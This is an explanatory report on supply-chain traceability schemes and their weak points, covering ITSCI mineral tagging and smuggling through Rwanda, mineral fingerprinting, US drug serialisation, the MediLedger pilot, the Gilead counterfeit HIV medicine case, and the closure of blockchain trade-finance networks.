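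ITSCI uses a central database run by one organisation, not a shared ledger. It keeps the output of individual mines confidential because publishing it could affect prices and competition, so outsiders are unlikely to spot a mine that declares more than it produces.

The tags changed how people behaved. ITSCI's *Good news from the end of the African tin supply chain* (2011) quotes the head of a government mining office in Manono, in southern DRC, who used to set up observation posts at night to look for smugglers. After tagging began, diggers came in every day to declare their output because they needed the tags. The account comes from ITSCI's own newsletter, but the incentive is plausible. It also gives anyone with ore from a banned mine a reason to get a tag.

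Later versions replaced some of the paperwork. In January 2019 RCS Global, a Berlin company that audits supply chains, started a barcode system with the mining company Société Minière de Bisunzu at Rubaya, in eastern DRC. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC* (2019), a government official tagged each sack and scanned the barcode with a handheld device, which uploaded the weight, the time and the official's identity. This makes it harder to change a sack's details later, but the official still has to know where the ore came from.

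### Why the tag does not hold the ore

A tag is attached to the sack, not to the ore inside. Someone can carry ore from a banned mine to an approved one before the agent arrives, and the agent will then put a genuine tag on the sack. ITSCI describes its agents as "regularly on site", which leaves many hours when they are absent. A sealed sack is safer in transit because a thief has to break the seal to refill it, but that protection ends when the processor opens the sack.

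Processing offers a particularly good opportunity to cheat. Suppose a processor buys 1,000 kg of tagged ore, and cleaning normally removes between 10% and 30% of the weight as waste. This lot is poor and loses 30%, leaving 700 kg. The processor can add 200 kg of cleaned, smuggled ore and record 900 kg. The reported loss is then 10%, which is within the normal range, so the records show no discrepancy, as with the coffee farm's 100 tonnes.

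Mixing also makes the fraud hard to undo. If a jeweller swaps a diamond, an investigator may find the original and put it back. But picking 200 kg of smuggled grains out of a 900 kg heap is impractical, so the buyer must accept or reject the whole heap.

### The dispute over ITSCI in 2022

In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness published *The ITSCI Laundromat*, which accused the scheme of letting large amounts of conflict minerals into legal trade. Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence* repeats its estimate that up to 90% of the minerals entering the scheme at one mining location over a few months did not come from approved mines. This upper estimate covers one place and a short period, so it can't be applied to all of ITSCI's mines.

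ITSCI first replied that no system can prevent all fraud and that the investigation lacked balance and evidence. After making new enquiries in the field, ITSCI (2022) published a longer response in June. It conceded that Global Witness had usefully reflected some of the difficulties of working in conflict areas, but called its picture exaggerated and its reporting selective. It strongly rejected any suggestion that it had helped people misuse the tags. Global Witness answered in *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) that ITSCI had failed to contest the allegations.

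Part of this argument is about intent. Smugglers can use an honestly run scheme on a large scale, and for the buyer the ore is just as bad as if the scheme were dishonest. Better evidence on the scale of the smuggling came two years later, when a rebel group took over one of the world's most important coltan mines.

### What UN investigators found after the fall of Rubaya

The M23, a Rwandan-backed rebel group, seized Rubaya in April 2024. The area produces about 15% of the world's tantalum, according to Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026). ITSCI had suspended tagging in parts of the surrounding Masisi territory in December 2023, and it extended the suspension to more of the territory in May 2024. Ore from the suspended areas could no longer enter the legal trade under a Congolese tag.

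The UN Group of Experts, which investigates breaches of sanctions for the Security Council, concluded that Congolese rebels fraudulently exported at least 150 tonnes of coltan to Rwanda in 2024, where it was mixed with Rwandan ore. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) reports that the experts called this the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chain on record. According to Swissinfo, they also estimated that the rebel group M23 was earning at least $800,000 a month by taxing the production and trade of 120 tonnes of coltan.

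In January and February 2025, M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the two main cities of eastern DRC. The experts reported to the United Nations in July 2025 that M23 fighters had looted more than 500 tonnes of tagged and untagged 3T minerals from exporters' warehouses (United Nations, 2025). Video shows them tearing off the tags. ITSCI cancelled the tags and logbooks at once, so nobody could use them to sell the ore. But the experts found that the looters took the ore to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production and sold it as Rwandan without needing the cancelled paperwork.

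ITSCI's records were correct throughout this episode. They listed the stolen sacks and marked them as unfit for trade, but the ore left the system once it could no longer be identified as coming from those sacks. A blockchain could have stored the cancellations more securely, but it could not have shown that ore reappearing under a different label was the stolen ore.

The experts' tonnages are less certain than their account of the method. They reported that 195 tonnes crossed the border at Goma in the last week of March 2025, based on a count of nine trucks and three smaller vehicles and an assumed load of 20 tonnes per truck and 5 tonnes per smaller vehicle. That total exceeds Rubaya's estimated monthly coltan output, so the vehicles may have carried stockpiles or other minerals, or been only partly full. M23 has kept the experts out of Goma since January 2025. Their *Midterm report of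 the Group of Experts* (2025) explains that they cross-checked witnesses, insiders, video and satellite images instead, and that the lack of access probably led them to under-report violations.

The July report also found that Boss Mining Solutions, a Rwandan exporter and ITSCI member, had bought some of the smuggled minerals. This was the first time since M23 took the mining area that the UN had named a company as allegedly complicit in trafficking looted Congolese minerals, according to Reuters' *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*.

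Global Witness has since made the larger claim that more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan have reached world markets. IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda* gives the group's estimate for the first year after Rubaya fell as at least 1,400 tonnes. At 120 tonnes a month, Rubaya would produce 1,440 tonnes in a year, so the estimate implies that nearly all of its coltan went to Rwanda. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes one of the group's sources as saying that an exporter from Kigali "puts the tags on the coltan from Masisi and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". If that is accurate, the exporter makes the false entry when tagging the coltan, and every later record repeats it. But this is one person's testimony, and it does not establish how much of ITSCI's Rwandan tonnage is smuggled.

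### Rwanda's answer, and ITSCI's

Rwanda's main defence is that it mines a lot of ore itself. The Rwanda Development Board declared domestic production of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of 3T minerals a year. The UN experts replied that Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records all contradicted this. In her quoted response to the July report, which concerned the conflict more than the ore, government spokesperson Yolande Makolo said the experts misrepresented Rwanda's security concerns, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*.

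Rwanda also opposed a regional commission of inquiry into the smuggling. Ministers from the region went ahead, and the commission was established in August 2025 to examine smuggling since 2022. In September 2026, Amnesty International said in a statement carried by allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) that the plunder of Congolese gold and coltan by M23 and Rwanda may amount to the war crime of pillage.

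In *3T mineral flows from the Great Lakes Region* (2026), ITSCI defends itself against the UN experts' report of June 2026 by comparing its own records with official Rwandan figures.

| Exports from Rwanda, in tonnes | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3T minerals, official figures | 9,987 | 13,295 | +33% |
| All 3T minerals, recorded by ITSCI | 7,463 | 6,646 | −11% |
| Tin, official figures | 4,859 | 7,700 | +58% |
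| Tin ore, recorded by ITSCI | 3,554 | 3,326 | −6% |

By subtraction, exports outside ITSCI rose from about 2,500 tonnes to 6,600. ITSCI accepts that smuggling into Rwanda seems to have grown in 2025, but argues that the increase can't have passed through its system. It also complains that the other traceability schemes in Rwanda publish less than it does.

This is a good reason not to blame ITSCI for the growth in exports. It doesn't show that the 6,646 tonnes were clean, because a company whose own mine is running out could include Congolese ore in its declared output even if that output stayed steady or fell. ITSCI acknowledges a high risk of cross-border fraud. It has suspended six exporters for failing to show that they had checked their suppliers, and in 2025 it stopped giving tags to mining companies that used several traceability schemes until they agreed on controls. A company with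 two sets of tags could declare its real output under one and use the other set on ore from anywhere.

### Circulor's tantalum ledger

Circulor, a British start-up, tried to improve the first entry. According to the law firm White & Case (2019), its Rwandan tantalum project was announced in October 2018 and used facial recognition and QR codes. LF Decentralized Trust reports that the system went live that autumn in three mines and an ore-sorting facility. Power Resources Group ran the mines. The stated goal was to "prove beyond doubt" that every bag of Rwandan tantalum ore came from a site without child or slave labour.

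The mining company's own staff made the entries. Ray Power, its chief executive, told Reuters in *Wooing investors, Rwanda hosts first tantalum-tracking blockchain* (2018) that the system was for workers with certified roles, such as the person in charge of traceability, who only had to click a button on a phone. Without a signal, the phone uploaded the entries in a batch later in the day. The plan was to follow the ore "from the pit-face to the refinery", according to CryptoSlate's *Rwanda Hosts First Tantalum-Tracking Blockchain Network*.

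Facial recognition helps by making it harder for a stranger with a stolen key to sign as the foreman, or for the foreman to deny an entry later. But it doesn't verify where the ore came from, so a foreman willing to tag a sack from across the border would still pass the check. ITSCI at least gives the tags to government agents, who do not own the ore, whereas here the seller's employees recorded the seller's goods.

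Power said the company was getting "an awful lot of traceability for very little extra work". That may be true for a mine with honest managers. The published accounts date from the launch and mostly describe how the system would work, so they don't show whether it ever caught a smuggled sack. It is unclear whether the mines still use it.

### The cobalt network

Ford, IBM, the battery maker LG Chem and the Chinese company Huayou Cobalt began a larger project in December 2018. It became the Responsible Sourcing Blockchain Network, which Volkswagen and Volvo later joined. The companies' main worry was child labour in the DRC's small hand-dug mines for cobalt, a battery metal. RCS Global, the auditor behind the barcodes at Rubaya, oversaw the work.

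The pilot avoided those small mines. IBM describes a supply chain that runs from an industrial mine owned by Huayou through a smelter and LG Chem's plant in South Korea to a Ford factory in the United States. Each company recorded its own stage on a permissioned blockchain built with Hyperledger Fabric. RCS Global assessed the participants against standards from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose guidance on conflict minerals the industry follows.

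Stockhead's *Ford just joined the 'ethical cobalt' blockchain gang* called the plan a "simulated sourcing scenario" when the companies announced it. CoinDesk's *IBM Ethical Mineral Sourcing Blockchain to Debut in Spring* (2019) reports that by November 2019 they had sent 1.5 tons of Congolese cobalt, about one small truckload, across three continents over five months, and that RCS Global attested that it met the OECD's standards from start to finish. The shipment confirmed the common expectation that companies on three continents can write to the same ledger.

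An industrial mine is much easier to vouch for than a hillside with hundreds of diggers, because it has one owner, a fence and production records, and an auditor can visit it. Somebody could still add hand-dug cobalt to the industrial material before or during smelting, and detecting that requires comparing how much goes into the smelter with how much comes out. Ford did not expect the blockchain to replace these checks. Ted Miller, who managed its energy storage research, said in Fastmarkets' *Ford, Huayou Cobalt in blockchain project to monitor DRC cobalt supplies* that the company still did audits and site visits.

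The network was due to go live in spring 2020. IBM's *Sourcing minerals responsibly with blockchain technology*, an undated page, calls it "fully deployed" and presents it as a layer on top of RCS Global's assurance data. It is unclear how much cobalt the network has tracked since the pilot, or whether it is still running. RCS Global helped IBM develop the product it was assuring, so its favourable verdict on the pilot deserves the same caution as GIA's checks for Tracr.

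### Checking the ore against the mine

The most practical defence against false tags is to check whether a mine could have produced what it declares. Suppose 40 diggers at a mine each produce about 3 kg of ore a day for 25 days a month. The mine should declare around 3,000 kg. If it declares 9,000 kg, something is wrong. If it declares 3,600 kg, an inspector can't conclude much, because the diggers may have hit a rich patch or worked longer hours. A careful cheat can therefore inflate a mine's declared output by perhaps a fifth every month without failing the check.

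ITSCI does such checks, and between October 2024 and March 2025 it opened 51 inquiries in Rwanda into implausible output or misrepresented origin, according to the United Nations experts. That is a lot for a small country, though an inquiry does not establish fraud. The experts also found that some exporters defended their volumes without the independent geological verification that industry standards require. Without it, the estimate of what a mine can produce may come from the people selling the ore.

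The same test works for a whole country. Rwanda officially exported 13,295 tonnes of 3T minerals in 2025, about 50% more than the upper end of the production range its own development board had claimed. Some of the difference may be innocent, since the two figures may cover different years and Rwanda can legally import ore, process it and export it again. ITSCI also believes that the export figures include metal from a Rwandan tin smelter. The gap of more than 4,000 tonnes still needs an explanation, and comparing the two figures was enough to reveal it without a blockchain.

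A laboratory can provide more direct evidence because 3T ores, unlike diamonds, often carry chemical traces that differ from one deposit to another. The German geological survey, BGR, has been developing a test based on these traces since 2006. BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* explains that the laboratory compares a sample from a shipment with reference samples from the mine named in its documents, and judges whether the stated origin is plausible. A laser vaporises a little of each of about 50 grains so that an instrument can measure their composition and estimate the ore's age.

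This approach suits the Rwandan problem well because testing a sack that supposedly comes from a Rwandan mine requires reference samples only from that mine. M23's control of Rubaya therefore doesn't prevent the test. Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski (2020), in *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting*, present the test as a way to make document-based tracing more credible, not to replace it.

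BGR reported encouraging early results. Its *Coltan fingerprint* describes a database of 25,000 data sets from more than 200 deposits, and trials in which scientists "unequivocally" identified known samples and distinguished mixtures from two sources. But a buyer also needs to know how often the test fails on a shipment that a smuggler has blended to pass it.

A 50-grain sample can miss small amounts of smuggled ore, even if the sample is perfectly random and the laboratory recognises every foreign grain. If 10% of the grains in a shipment are smuggled, the chance that all 50 are genuine is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the test will almost certainly pick up at least one foreign grain. If 1% are smuggled, the chance of missing them is about 61%. In practice, the laboratory needs to find several foreign grains, because ore varies within a single mine and one odd grain proves little. The test is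 therefore much better at detecting a sack filled across the border than a small amount of smuggled ore mixed into a large, genuine shipment.

Fingerprinting is also optional, and it has to happen before smelting, which destroys the chemical traces. Someone must choose a sack to test, pay for the analysis and hold the shipment until the results are ready. Plausibility checks are cheap enough to run on every mine, so their best use may be to choose which sacks to send to the laboratory.

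## Prescription medicines: serial numbers, MediLedger and forged histories

A bottle of pills is much easier to track than a sack of ore, because its contents aren't mixed with those of other bottles on the way to the customer and the company that fills it can print a different number on every bottle. In serialisation, the maker gives each unit its own number and records it. US law requires this for prescription medicines. Even so, a Maryland wholesaler sold pharmacies thousands of bottles of black-market HIV medicine, along with false records of where they came from.

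### What the law requires

Congress approved the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013, and its strictest requirements were due in November 2023 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*). Each package must carry a barcode containing a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date (Freyr, *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*). A lot can contain thousands of packages, so identifying a single package requires both the product code and the serial number.

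Companies may trade only with authorised partners, broadly those with the right licence or registration. With each sale, the seller gives the buyer transaction information (what it sold, when and to whom) and a transaction statement declaring that it got the medicine from an authorised company. Until the law's final stage took effect, the seller also had to pass on a transaction history listing every earlier sale back to the maker. People in the trade call these documents a medicine's pedigree.

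Pharmacies send back unopened medicines they don't need, and wholesalers resell them. A dishonest pharmacy could keep the real package and return a fake, so a wholesaler has to verify the serial number with the maker before reselling a returned package.

The first three rows below come from a summary by the California State Board of Pharmacy.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Companies pass on pedigrees for each lot, on paper if they like, and deal only with authorised partners |
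| 2018 | Makers put a serial number on each package |
| 2019 | Wholesalers trade only in numbered packages and accept returns only with matching transaction data |
| November 2023 | Original date for exchanging data electronically about each package |
| 27 November 2024 | End of a one-year "stabilisation period" |
| 27 November 2027 | End of the current exemption for small pharmacies |

The FDA has twice postponed the last deadline, which applies to small pharmacies. RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules* describes the first extension, to November 2026. On 6 August 2026 the FDA added another year to finish assessing whether small pharmacies can comply, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. A pharmacy counts as small if its owner employs 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security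 Act* offers no general extension to manufacturers, wholesalers or larger pharmacies, and any that can't comply must ask for a waiver.

*Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), from the independent pharmacists' association NCPA, says small pharmacies must still buy from authorised partners, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction data. But these pharmacies, which supply many patients, will be the last to join the electronic system.

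### The MediLedger pilot

In 2019 the FDA asked companies to test ways of meeting the final requirements. It selected twenty projects, which ran between May 2019 and June 2020. The FDA's *DSCSA Pilot Project Program* stresses that selecting a project did not mean endorsing its technology. One of the projects was MediLedger, a shared ledger led by the technology company Chronicled.

The MediLedger pilot had 23 participants, including Pfizer, Novartis, Gilead, three large wholesalers, Walgreens and Walmart. The smallest of its three pharmacy companies had 1,000 employees, so the pilot provided little evidence about small pharmacies.

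The ledger represented each package as a token with one owner at a time. Only a product's authorised maker could create tokens for it. To sell a package, the owner sent the buyer a private message with the business details, along with its half of a ledger entry. The buyer checked the message, added its own half and posted the completed entry. A program on the ledger then confirmed that the seller was the recorded owner and moved the token to the buyer, so nobody could sell the same token twice.

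Rival companies did not want to publish their sales, so the ledger stored only hashes and zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a transfer follows the rules, without revealing who sold what to whom.

MediLedger's report concluded that the system was feasible and affordable. It assumed that Americans buy 4.5 billion packages a year and that each one involves about six transactions, an average of 856 transactions a second. The target was 2,000 a second, to cope with busy periods. Running the ledger's computers would cost the whole industry $5 million to $10 million a year, or between 0.1 and 0.2 cents a package. Privacy would add to what each company spent on its own computers. A version that hid every link between one transfer and the next needed ten times as many servers to produce the proofs, although a newer technique cut that to about twice as many.

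These figures are estimates from a prototype. The report says the system "could be engineered" to reach the target speed, and it gives no count of fakes caught. Chronicled also hoped to sell the finished product.

The report considers ordinary mistakes, such as when a wholesaler receives 101 bottles but the electronic file lists only 100. The extra bottle may be a packing error or a fake. About three-quarters of the participants wanted the system to check the extra bottle's number with the maker. If the maker confirmed it, one option was for the ledger to record the missing transfer automatically. This would keep medicines moving to patients, but it would also give a clean record to any bottle that somebody had slipped into the delivery, as long as its number was genuine.

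### Why most companies do without a shared ledger

MediLedger's participants thought the system would need 80% to 90% of the industry to reach critical mass. They counted more than 1,300 manufacturers, over 100 distributors and 67,000 pharmacy locations. Their main worries about adoption were data ownership and discomfort with blockchains.

The participants preferred a single neutral platform because they feared that many separate systems would become inconsistent with one another. In another pilot report, *FDA Pilot Project Program*, the software company TraceLink instead expected a mix of technologies and standards, which is roughly what the industry got. Companies send each other files in EPCIS, a standard format from GS1.

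The most likely reason is that the law can work without a common ledger. A buyer can message its seller for the data it needs, and a wholesaler with a returned package can message the maker for an answer. Even in MediLedger's design, companies sent the business details privately, using the same EPCIS format, so the ledger added to the existing exchange rather than replacing it.

An investigator who wants a bottle's full history has to gather it from several firms, because each holds only its own part. MediLedger argued that its network could query every firm at once and return an answer in near real time, while other systems might take days or weeks. That speed is an advantage in an emergency, but only if nearly every firm has joined.

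In June 2023 Chronicled sold MediLedger's Product Verification System, the medicine-checking part of its business, to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which supports the state bodies that regulate pharmacies. Chronicled said it wanted to concentrate on contracts and chargebacks. A chargeback arises when a hospital has negotiated a low price with a drug maker but buys through a wholesaler. The wholesaler sells at the low price and claims the difference back from the maker.

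Chronicled kept the MediLedger network for contract pricing. A shared ledger suits this work better than it suits tracking bottles, because a contract price is whatever the two sides agreed on.

### What the maker can and cannot confirm

To check a package today, a pharmacist or inspector scans its barcode, and a network called the Verification Router Service sends the query to the maker. According to NABP, the reply is almost immediate and is "verified", "not verified" or an error that needs more investigation. The maker is the authority on which numbers it issued, just as MIT is on its degrees, so no one else needs to hold a copy of the list.

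Checking a serial number against those the maker has issued works very well against invented numbers. Suppose a maker has issued 5 million random 12-digit serial numbers for one product. There are a trillion possibilities, so a forger's guess has a one in 200,000 chance of being right. But if the maker numbers its bottles in sequence, a forger who has seen one bottle can easily guess the next number.

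A forger does better to copy a real serial number than to invent one. If 500 fakes carry the number of one genuine bottle, all 500 will pass a simple check that the maker issued that number. To catch the copies, the maker has to keep a record of earlier checks. Two scans an hour apart in Ohio and Florida would be suspicious, but two scans a week apart might be a wholesaler and then a pharmacy checking the same bottle.

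European countries deal with copied serial numbers by having the pharmacy retire the number when it dispenses the medicine. US law doesn't require this, and MediLedger's participants considered that a serious gap. The table compares the arrangements.

| Fraud | Maker confirms it issued the number | Pharmacy also retires the number | Ledger records the current owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Caught | Caught | Caught |
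| One real number on 500 fakes | All pass | Only the first to reach a patient passes | Caught when two firms claim the number |
| Copy checked before the original | Copy passes | Copy passes, original fails | Copy passes if its seller owns the original |
| Genuine bottle bought back from a patient | Passes | Caught | Caught if the seller is not the recorded owner |
| Genuine bottle with different contents | Passes | Passes if not yet retired | Passes if the seller is the recorded owner |

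A system that retires serial numbers can therefore flag the genuine bottle instead of the fake. If the fake reaches a patient first, the pharmacist who later scans the genuine bottle gets the alert. The pharmacist learns that something is wrong but not which patient has the fake.

The last row is the hardest to fix because the number is on the outside of the package, and only the seal connects it to the pills. If someone has substituted the contents, the maker can truthfully confirm the number even though the bottle contains the wrong medicine.

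These checks also work only if somebody makes them. The law requires verification for returned and suspect packages, not for every sale. In January 2025 an inspector in Arkansas used a phone to check a package of Ozempic, a diabetes drug, and confirmed that it was illegitimate. The state suspended the seller's licence after an emergency hearing. The check was quick and useful, but the pharmacy had already quarantined the package, so somebody suspected it before the scan.

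By May 2026 more than 150 regulators were using the tool, and NABP reported that they had scanned thousands of units. Those scans are enough to support investigations, but with 4.5 billion packages a year, they are far too few to find fakes by chance.

### The Gilead case

Gilead Sciences makes Biktarvy and Descovy, two widely used HIV medicines. In 2021 it sued Safe Chain Solutions, the Maryland wholesaler, and dozens of other companies and people. A judge unsealed the case in January 2022. Gilead put the total at 85,247 counterfeit bottles worth $250 million, POZ reported. The company worked with US marshals and local police to seize medicines and documents at 17 sites in nine states. Some bottles held authentic medicine but came with faked documents, and others held painkillers or an antipsychotic drug, according to Fierce Pharma. Safe Chain said it had never knowingly sold counterfeits.

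Patients and pharmacies exposed the fraud. In August 2020 a pharmacy in California reported that a patient had returned a bottle of Biktarvy with the wrong medicine inside. Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) alleges that Gilead asked Safe Chain for the bottle's pedigree at least five times over the next six months, and that Safe Chain refused or didn't answer. Gilead says Safe Chain meanwhile bought more than 8,000 further bottles from the same supplier for over $20 million.

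Safe Chain finally produced the pedigree in February 2021, along with those for two other bottles. According to the pedigrees, Gilead had sold the medicine to an authorised distributor in Puerto Rico, which had then sold it to Safe Chain's supplier. Gilead looked up the lot numbers and found that it had never sold those lots to that distributor. The distributor said the supplier was not its customer.

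Gilead then obtained an earlier version of one pedigree, which Safe Chain had sent to a pharmacy when it sold the bottle. It showed Gilead selling directly to the supplier, which should have been an obvious warning, since Gilead sells HIV medicines in the US only to 16 authorised distributors and lists them on its website. It also omitted the Puerto Rican distributor and the date and reference number of the first sale. Data in the two files showed that Safe Chain had created the pharmacy's version on 8 January 2021, the day of the sale to the pharmacy, and Gilead's version on 19 February, three days before sending it.

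A shared ledger that stored whatever the wholesaler wrote would have exposed the switch between versions, but not that the first version was false. Under MediLedger's stricter rules, only Gilead could have created a bottle's token, and the supplier could not have sold a token it didn't own. Gilead had taken part in the MediLedger pilot, whose report came out before the California pharmacy's complaint.

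Still, these rules protect only buyers who refuse bottles without a token. The buyers in this case had many simpler warnings. Gilead's complaint describes pedigrees with blank fields, and others that showed the same medicine arriving in several states on one day or leaving a distributor before it had arrived. Prices were below what Gilead charged its own distributors. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown within seconds that the suppliers were not registered.

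Checking serial numbers with Gilead would not have been enough either. Many of the bottles came from "buyback schemes", in which dealers paid patients on the street for their medicine. A bottle that Gilead had sold and a pharmacy had dispensed would still carry a number Gilead had issued, so a simple check would verify it unless there was a rule for retiring numbers.

The courts have mostly sided with Gilead. In July 2023 the judge in the civil case kept the assets of two other defendants frozen. According to the ruling, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023), "made-up pedigrees" and altered packaging had concealed the street-level buybacks. Safe Chain settled in February 2024. The deal required it to forfeit $2.7 million (Partnership for Safe Medicines, *Safe Chain settles unsafe med case*) and barred it from buying certain Gilead products (Law360,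 *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*).

In the criminal case, a federal court in Florida convicted Safe Chain's founders, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, in October 2025 and sentenced them the following March to 18 and 20 years in prison. A third defendant, Adam Brosius, pleaded guilty and received 97 months. The Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* puts the brothers' own purchases at more than 28,000 bottles, for which they paid over $92.8 million. Gilead's total is higher because it covers sales by the whole alleged ring. One patient testified to losing consciousness for 24 hours after taking an antipsychotic from a bottle of HIV medicine. The brothers had ignored repeated concerns from Safe Chain's director of compliance. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*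 lists the case as under appeal.

The trade in second-hand HIV medicine seems to have continued. In April 2026 Gilead sued ten pharmacies and 15 people, alleging that they had sold diverted bottles on websites where pharmacies trade with one another. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Pain Relief Rx, et al* (2026) reports that most of the evidence came from a co-operating pharmacist, who spent about four months buying suspect bottles on four of these websites.

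## Why some projects closed and others lasted

TradeLens closed after tracking more than 70 million containers. MediLedger worked in a trial but never became the drug industry's common system, while ITSCI is still tagging sacks of ore despite years of evidence of smuggling. A project's survival seems to have depended less on the reliability of its records than on whether the people who did the work, or paid for it, got something in return.

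| Project | Who entered the data | Who paid | Who benefited | What tied the record to the goods | Could an outsider inspect the goods? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Food Trust | Growers, packers, distributors | Members paid IBM; suppliers also bore the cost of labelling and entry | Mostly retailers | Labels with lot codes | Yes, but inspection rarely reveals the farm | Off sale since May 2025; may still serve existing customers |
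| TradeLens | Shippers, carriers, ports, customs | Shippers, forwarders and banks, but too few of them | Firms that needed to locate containers | Container number and seal | Rarely, until someone emptied the container | Closed in early 2023 |
| Tracr | De Beers, then cutters and GIA | De Beers, plus a small fee per stone from its buyers | De Beers, and jewellers who need proof of origin | Scans of the stone | Yes, GIA can compare it with the scan | Growing |
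| ITSCI | Government agents, processors, exporters | Companies in the mineral trade | Electronics makers, and exporters who need tags to sell | A tag on the sack | Yes, with an optional laboratory test before smelting | Operating, on a central database |
| MediLedger | Drug makers, wholesalers, pharmacies | The industry was to share the running costs | Wholesalers, pharmacies, patients | Serial number on the package | Yes, the maker can check the number and a laboratory the pills | Chronicled sold the medicine-checking part and kept the network for contract prices |

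De Beers makes the first entries on Tracr, probably pays most of the cost, and gains when a shopper prefers a diamond of known origin. Exporters in ITSCI need its tags to sell their ore. TradeLens had no comparable group, because the companies that supplied most of its data were not the ones meant to pay.

### Three trade-finance networks

Banks built similar networks for trade finance, the loans and payment guarantees that support international sales. Many of their records were promises to pay. A bank creates such a promise by signing it, so the record is true as soon as the bank makes it. The networks still relied on invoices and shipping documents that could be false, but less directly than systems that track mangoes or ore.

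Twelve European banks and IBM owned we.trade, which began handling real transactions in March 2019. In a memo dated 26 May 2022, it told shareholders that it was closing because they could not agree on how to finance further investment, according to *we.trade calls it quits after running out of cash* in Global Trade Review. Four days later, it said publicly that transactions were growing every month, but too slowly to sustain the company (quoted in Wass, 2022). Ledger Insights, which covers business uses of blockchain, reports that we.trade lost €8 million on revenue of €4 million in 2020. By the middle of that year, only two of the banks that owned it had fully deployed it.

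Marco Polo signed up more than 30 banks, but GTR's *Marco Polo brings in liquidators as funds run dry* reports that its first two products attracted only a handful of transactions. David Sutter, Marco Polo's chief product officer, told Wass that "the technology was not the problem". Banks had designed the product to solve their own problems, and their corporate customers didn't want it. Marco Polo then switched to selling payment software and hoped for a $12 million deal with Bank of America, which pulled out in January 2023. An Irish court appointed provisional liquidators on 22 February, according to The Irish Times' *Provisional liquidators appointed to software firm with €5.2m debts* (2023).

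GTR reports that Bank of America withdrew after several prominent blockchain projects collapsed in late 2022. These presumably included TradeLens, which announced its closure that November. If so, one failure helped cause another, so the closures are not fully independent evidence about the technology.

Contour handled letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents the agreed documents. In tests it cut processing time from an average of ten days to less than one. Nine banks invested and 22 joined as members, but a source told Ledger Insights that Contour was processing only 60 to 70 transactions a month (*Blockchain trade finance network Contour to shutter*). On 27 October 2023 Contour told members that it would stop operating on 30 November, blaming a difficult investment climate. GTR's *Contour to shut down as bank shareholders pull funding* adds that none of the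 banks would lead a new funding round.

Contour's chief executive, Carl Wegner, told GTR that "proofs of concept are always 100% successful" and that a hundredth transaction would be more impressive. DigFin's *Digitizing trade finance in the post-Contour world* (2024) explains why so few banks reached that point. One founding bank took more than two years to start using the network. Banks also kept sending their transactions through SWIFT, the messaging system they already shared, so Contour added to their existing work.

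Contour's software outlasted the company. Finextra's *Xalts to acquire Contour Network to build Plaid for Trade* reports that Xalts, a financial technology firm, bought the software within months of the closure notice. XDC Ventures acquired it in October 2025 and planned to restructure it with new capital and add payments in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, CoinDesk (2025) reported.

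### How many projects survived

The most systematic count is an early one, Vadgama and Tasca's *An Analysis of Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains Between 2010 and 2020* (2020). It covers 271 projects, using mostly public information collected in May and June 2020. Vadgama and Tasca classed 23.2% of the projects as in production, 45.4% as pilots, 21.8% as in development and 9.6% as failed. They counted a project as failed if they confirmed that its owners had abandoned it, if its website and social media accounts had gone, or if it had published no update for more than a year.

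The 9.6% failure rate is weak evidence of how long such projects last, because more than half of them had started in 2017 or 2018 and many had hardly had time to fail. TradeLens was on sale when Vadgama and Tasca did their research, and it would have fitted their description of a successful project in production. They also found that only 1.7% of projects using Hyperledger software had failed, compared with 14.5% of those using the public blockchain Ethereum, but the Hyperledger figure represents a single failure among about 58 projects. TradeLens and we.trade, which both used Hyperledger Fabric, closed within the next three years.

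Smaller studies give higher figures. *Blockchain in agriculture* (2021) lists 7 of 29 commercial, government and charity projects, or 24%, as suspected to be inactive. *A Serverless Distributed Ledger for Enterprises* (2021) reports that the companies interviewed had abandoned 90% of their Hyperledger Fabric trials, mostly because of cost and complexity. A trial typically took six to twelve months, and many cost over $1 million. The paper proposes a competing design, so it may be biased against Fabric, and its 90% figure covers abandoned trials rather than closures of working networks.

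The often-repeated claim that 92% of blockchain projects fail comes from a count of inactive projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Deloitte's *Evolution of blockchain technology* examined the blockchain projects there. According to PYMNTS's *Majority Of 26K Blockchain Projects Abandoned Within Months Of Launching*, only 8% were active, meaning that someone had updated them in the previous six months. The share was 15% for projects created by organisations and 7% for those created by individuals. This method counts a student's abandoned experiment as a failure and omits companies' private software.

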